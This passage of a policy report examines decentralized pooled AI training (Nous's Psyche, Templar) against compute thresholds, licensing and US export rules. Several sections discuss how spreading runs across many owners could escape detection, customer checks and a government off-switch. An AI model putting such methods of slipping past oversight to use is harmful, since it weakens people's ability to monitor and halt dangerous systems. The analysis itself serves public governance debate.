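Even an idle GPU may not be available for pooling. The owner has to trust outside software, the customer's contract has to allow lending, and the payment has to cover at least the electricity. The gap between jobs must also be long enough, so Psyche suits a server that is free all night much better than one that is free for 15 minutes. A 40-billion-parameter model takes up 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a machine with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would spend about 11 minutes downloading it before doing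 any work.

Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest data centers each hold the equivalent of about 300,000. If half of all chips were idle, a network would need less than 4% of the idle ones to match such a data center. On Epoch AI's assumptions about speed, Templar had the equivalent of roughly 1,500 H100s, or 0.01% of the world's total. Even if Quesnelle overestimates the number of idle chips by a factor of five, there are still plenty, but very few owners have lent theirs to the networks so far.

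### Whether pooling changes who leads

Large companies can use the same methods, including those Nous publishes for free. Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any useful innovation quickly and to keep their lead, because efficient communication doesn't reduce the need for compute and they have far more of it. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, and Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several data centers.

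Supporters can reply that methods for training over home or office connections help scattered hardware owners more than large companies. Scattered owners can't train together without them, while a company that can afford a giant data center has little reason to use them, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the leading companies to do so. Pooling could therefore give more people a decent model even if the leaders stayed ahead. This is a reasonable defense of a modest goal, but Quesnelle's goal is harder. He told TWiT that philosophy won't win people over and that open models "have to be the best" to succeed, which makes a lasting gap in compute a serious problem.

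The other difficulty is that people who want open weights can already get strong ones from companies that train in the ordinary way. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral has published those of Large 4. In November 2026, Nous included Muse Glimmer 30B, from Meta's current family of models, in a comparison of mostly open models. This suggests that Meta still releases some weights, but doesn't prove it.

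Nous relies on such companies too. Quesnelle said in October 2025 that it was working toward a Hermes model that wouldn't depend on a large company's goodwill, but Hermes 4.3 started from a base model by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and in it Nous thanks companies like Alibaba for providing "the raw materials". Nous retrained Qwen to stop repeating the Chinese government's positions. On Nous's own test of 803 questions, the share of answers that repeated them fell from 22% to 0.9%. Nous doesn't claim to have removed every trace of the original outlook, but a small company was able to change a good deal about a model that it could never have afforded to pre-train.

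The best remaining argument for pooled pre-training is that it provides insurance. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training would matter most if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so, which is what Quesnelle feared Meta would do. People could keep using models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind. It makes sense to build a network before anyone needs it, because building one takes years. The network would also have to be able to train a competitive replacement, and the largest pooled runs have been far too small for that.

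## What pooled training means for thresholds, licenses and export controls (2024 to 2026)

Quesnelle has said little in public about particular laws. His clearest remark on licensing came in October 2025, when he explained to TWiT why the machines on Psyche use a blockchain to agree on the state of a run. He said that in about a year "every data center could potentially need a license", and gave this as a reason to build a network without a central point. He didn't name a government or say what Nous would do if licensing came. So he had regulation in mind when he designed the network, but he didn't describe a plan to break the law.

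Running Psyche's coordinator on a blockchain would do little to protect the network from licensing. The duty to get a license would fall on whoever owns the GPUs, and Psyche's large runs have depended on data-center hardware. Owners who couldn't get licenses would have to drop out, and few home machines could replace theirs. The coordinator would still be on the blockchain, but it would lack the machines for a large run.

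### Would a California bill have outlawed open models?

Quesnelle's other remark comes from Raoul Pal's podcast in January 2026. The episode notes, Real Vision's *URGENT* (2026), describe him as wanting to keep nation-states from controlling AI through a few select companies. According to a machine-made summary, he said that a California bill, numbered 1071 in the summary, could have made open-source AI illegal. He almost certainly meant SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

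SB 1047 would not have banned open models. Its first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and later versions added a cost threshold of $100 million, as Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, recounts in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (October 2024). Nous has trained nothing close to that size. Consilience would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP if Nous had finished it as planned, about a twentieth of the compute threshold, and that compute would have cost roughly $10 million at ordinary cloud prices. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. At the speed of the Hermes 4.3 run, Psyche would have needed more than 30 years to perform that much computation.

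Developers above the threshold would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, and be able to shut the model down. The heaviest fines were 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and they applied only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. An early draft required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but the legislature removed that in August 2024. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Lawfare that he had made significant changes in response to open-source developers. One limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, since otherwise nobody who published weights could have complied.

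The worry makes more sense for Meta than for Nous. Meta can't control what other people do with the weights it publishes, and it might well have stopped publishing them if it had a duty of care for its largest models. Nous was building on Llama in 2024, so a law that made Meta more cautious could have hurt Nous without applying to it. That is a fair complaint about the bill, but a much weaker one than Quesnelle's claim that it could have made open-source AI illegal.

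### What a threshold counts

The laws enacted so far set similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, has applied since January 2026 to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The table compares the two compute thresholds with the pooled runs. The figures for actual and possible networks come from Epoch AI, except the one for Consilience, which is derived from Nous's own plan.

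| Run or legal line | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Largest pooled runs by December 2025 | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 |
| Consilience, had Nous finished it | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act, safety evaluations | 10^25 |
| Network as fast as Folding@home at its peak, 100 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 |
| Network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10^27 |

Even at the top of the range, the pooled runs used only about 1/17 of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and 1/170 of that needed to reach California's. If they kept growing 20-fold a year from the end of 2025, they would cross the European threshold around the end of 2026 and California's in the second half of 2027. Templar's model, complete by March 2026, probably used no more compute than the top of the 2025 range, so it doesn't suggest growth that fast.

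Pooled runs have probably already passed a lower European threshold. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model that generates text generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Its provider then has lighter duties. One is publishing a summary of the training data, which is required for open models too.

All these thresholds apply to the total compute that goes into a model, wherever the machines are. Spreading a run over a hundred sites doesn't reduce the total or change the developer's legal duties. It makes the total harder for anyone else to see, which is the part of the problem that interests Ball.

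Ball already disliked compute thresholds for other reasons. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually catches small companies, and lawmakers have to raise it. But developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Ball gives the example of GPT-4, which models with only 8 billion parameters matched on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. Reasoning models, which give better answers when they have longer to work on a question, further weaken the link between training compute and ability. He thought OpenAI's o1 models would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, so he saw the bill as going out of date before it could become law.

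Decentralized training can also make a large run harder to detect. SB 1047 would have made data center operators check the identity of any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and the US Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule. An operator sees only its own machines, so a run spread over several operators might not trigger the check at any of them. Ball's argument is strong against such customer checks but weaker against a duty on a developer that trains openly under its own name, as Nous does.

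Ball thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely, and it still looks unlikely. He also said nobody knew whether one training run could span data centers with different owners. Within about two months, Nous showed that it could by training its 15-billion-parameter model on hardware from five suppliers.

Pooling also undermines an assumption behind the revenue tests, that whoever trains a huge model must be rich. Lawmakers used these tests to spare small companies, and for now the revenue and compute tests mostly cover the same developers. But a pooled network could in principle train a model above 10^26 FLOP while the organization behind it earned very little. That organization would then escape California's heavier duties, though its model could be as dangerous as a large company's.

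### Ball's critic

One of Ball's readers accepted nearly all of this and thought it was bad news. In a comment under the Hyperdimensional article, the reader argues that the damage goes well beyond thresholds, because almost every enforceable way of governing AI relies on chips. The reader wants developers to test for dangerous abilities, and wants dangerous models to stay in few hands until the world has had time to prepare, for instance by improving its cybersecurity. Most proposals for achieving this, the reader says, rely on voluntary compliance, and when someone refuses, compute is by far the best place to enforce the rule. The reader considers it kinder to switch off a company's data center than to jail its employees. The reader applies the same reasoning to countries, since ideas and people who work for a foreign military are hard to control, and GPUs, unlike people, have no rights.

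Ball in effect argues that governments should not assume they can control AI at all. He compares trying to do so to the war on drugs, which drove the trade out of sight, and would rather have governments build institutions to cope with AI as it spreads. But coping takes time, and a reader who favors compute controls wants them in order to gain that time. So they disagree mainly about how dangerous the models will be and how soon. Ball's approach is probably enough if a model that anyone can download will never do worse than help with ordinary crime. But if one could help somebody start an epidemic, it matters a lot whether it spreads this year or in five years.

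The reader's point about jail should also worry people who favor pooling. If a government is determined to stop a training run but can't do it by switching off a building, it can still punish the engineers who design the run and the owners who lend their GPUs. Quesnelle has argued for making people liable for what their AI does, so he may not object to part of this. But a network whose hardware is hard to regulate could expose its contributors to harsher enforcement.

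### Detection and the missing off-switch

Kryś and colleagues give the fullest treatment of oversight. They separate multi-site training, which they call distributed training, from decentralized training, a distinction that policy debates often miss. The same algorithms help both, but in multi-site training one company directs several of its data centers, so a regulator still knows whom to contact. In decentralized training a community provides the hardware, and in the purest form nobody directs the run.

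Unlike a giant data center, the sites in a pooled run may look like any other server room. Kryś and colleagues think that network traffic patterns could sometimes reveal such a run, but only if cloud providers share information. They also find that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Detection is not much of a problem with Nous itself, which streamed one run live on a website and keeps the state of its Psyche runs on a public ledger. The worry is what other people might do with the methods Nous has published.

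Kryś and colleagues also expect pooling, along with cheaper hardware and better algorithms, to help spread advanced capabilities. They point out that post-training works particularly well over slow connections, and Hermes 4.3 supports this. Post-training may be the more pressing concern for now, since a network can add abilities to a strong open model with comparatively little compute.

Their other concern is the off-switch. Some safety researchers want governments to be able to halt the training and use of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Open weights already make this difficult, because nobody can recall them. But running a large model for many users requires specialized hardware, which is mostly in big clusters that a government can find. A self-organizing network could remove this remaining means of control if people used it to run models as well as train them. Kryś and colleagues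 say that people in the field recognize the problem but have no clear solution.

No network had reached that point when they wrote in July 2025, although Prime Intellect had made it a stated goal. Psyche hadn't either, because Nous screened the GPU owners and decided when its own runs ended. Quesnelle told TWiT he wanted a system with no single source of failure. The closer a network like Psyche gets to that, the harder it becomes for anyone, including its founders, to stop it. He didn't discuss cases where someone has a good reason to stop a run.

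How much this weakens data center rules depends on the size of model they target. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can affect, insofar as enforcement relies on training in large data centers. If pooled networks can manage a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, controlling large data centers can't prevent models of that size, though it can still cover a run of 10^26. A network the size of Folding@home would raise the limit to about 2 × 10^25, above the European threshold but below California's. So a government could still use data centers to oversee the most powerful models, but it would struggle to stop older capabilities from spreading. That would get harder even without pooling, because a given amount of compute produces a better model every year.

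Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that governments require owners to register any cluster above a set level of computing speed or memory. Registration would tell governments about smaller sites than a licensing system for giant data centers would, but it would also require paperwork from a great many owners who have nothing to do with training large models.

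Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized training is good overall, and they don't conclude that governments should stop it. They suggest judging it by the risk it adds to what already exists. If it stays well behind the frontier and defenses improve, governments may not need to intervene. They also see two benefits. First, cheap models that many people own together could protect individuals and countries from losing power to a few AI providers, which is close to Quesnelle's own argument. Second, decentralized training could give models access to private data. People and companies hold far more text, video and sensor readings than the public internet does, and they might let a model learn from this data if it never left their own machines.

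The second benefit would be hard to get from Psyche as Nous designed it. Psyche checks for cheating by having another machine repeat the calculation, which is impossible if only the owner may see the data. Participants who trust each other, such as a group of hospitals, could use private data in a network, but they would have little need for a system built for strangers.

### Export controls

Quesnelle doesn't appear to have taken a public position on export controls. The closest he came on TWiT was to agree that a chip shortage had pushed DeepSeek to be inventive. "Necessity is truly the mother of invention," he said, and he compared DeepSeek's engineers to the crew of Apollo 13. This remark is about engineering, and someone could agree with it whether they support or oppose the controls.

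Ball writes that nearly everyone in AI research would gain from better decentralized training, and that Chinese developers have an additional reason to want it because US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Methods that work with scattered or older hardware are more useful to developers who can't easily buy a new cluster.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect export controls to remain effective, because low-communication methods don't reduce the compute developers need. A country with too few chips would still have too few after connecting them all. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules could pay more attention to the networking equipment inside each server and to chip memory speed, which still matter however slow the connection between sites is.

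Pooling could make a bigger difference if it let a developer use chips in other countries, though ordinary cloud rental already did that. For years the US government did not treat such rental as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in another country. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), by early 2026 the government had reopened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, while Congress was taking more interest in restricting remote access.

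A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The main requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such service have 90 days to get a license.

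"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, that many chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's line for a single model but several times more than the largest pooled runs of 2025. If each of the 24 nodes behind Hermes 4.3 had eight H100s, Psyche was at about a quarter of the threshold. Templar, with the equivalent of roughly 1,500 H100s, was at about twice the threshold.

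It is unclear whether the rule covers a pooled network. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers work together as one, dividing the load and keeping copies of the same data, and that a digital connection between them is enough. The machines in a pooled run similarly divide up the training data, and each keeps a copy of the same model. The rule also covers later changes of use, so it might apply to an owner who bought chips for ordinary hosting and then lent them to a network.

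However, the definition seems to fit one operator with several sites better than many independent owners. The requirement also depends on what the provider knows, and someone who lends a server to a network may not know who else is taking part. Who receives the compute also matters. When Nous directs a run and publishes the result, it isn't providing compute to a Chinese company, even if Chinese companies later download the model. If a Chinese company commissioned the run, the case for requiring a license would be much stronger.

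The rule helps pooled networks in one respect, because it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including the export classification for model weights. Every machine in a Psyche run holds the whole model, so the weights cross a border whenever a foreign owner joins. The change has little practical effect for now, because the old controls exempted open weights and started at 10^26 FLOP, and the government had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce them.

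The remote-access rule is harder to follow on a network that anyone can join without approval. Complying requires someone to identify who a run is for and track its compute, and Nous could do both as long as it controls who takes part. If nobody ran the network, each GPU owner would have to do this while seeing only a small part of the run. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the method for adding up linked data centers among the main points on which companies should consider commenting.
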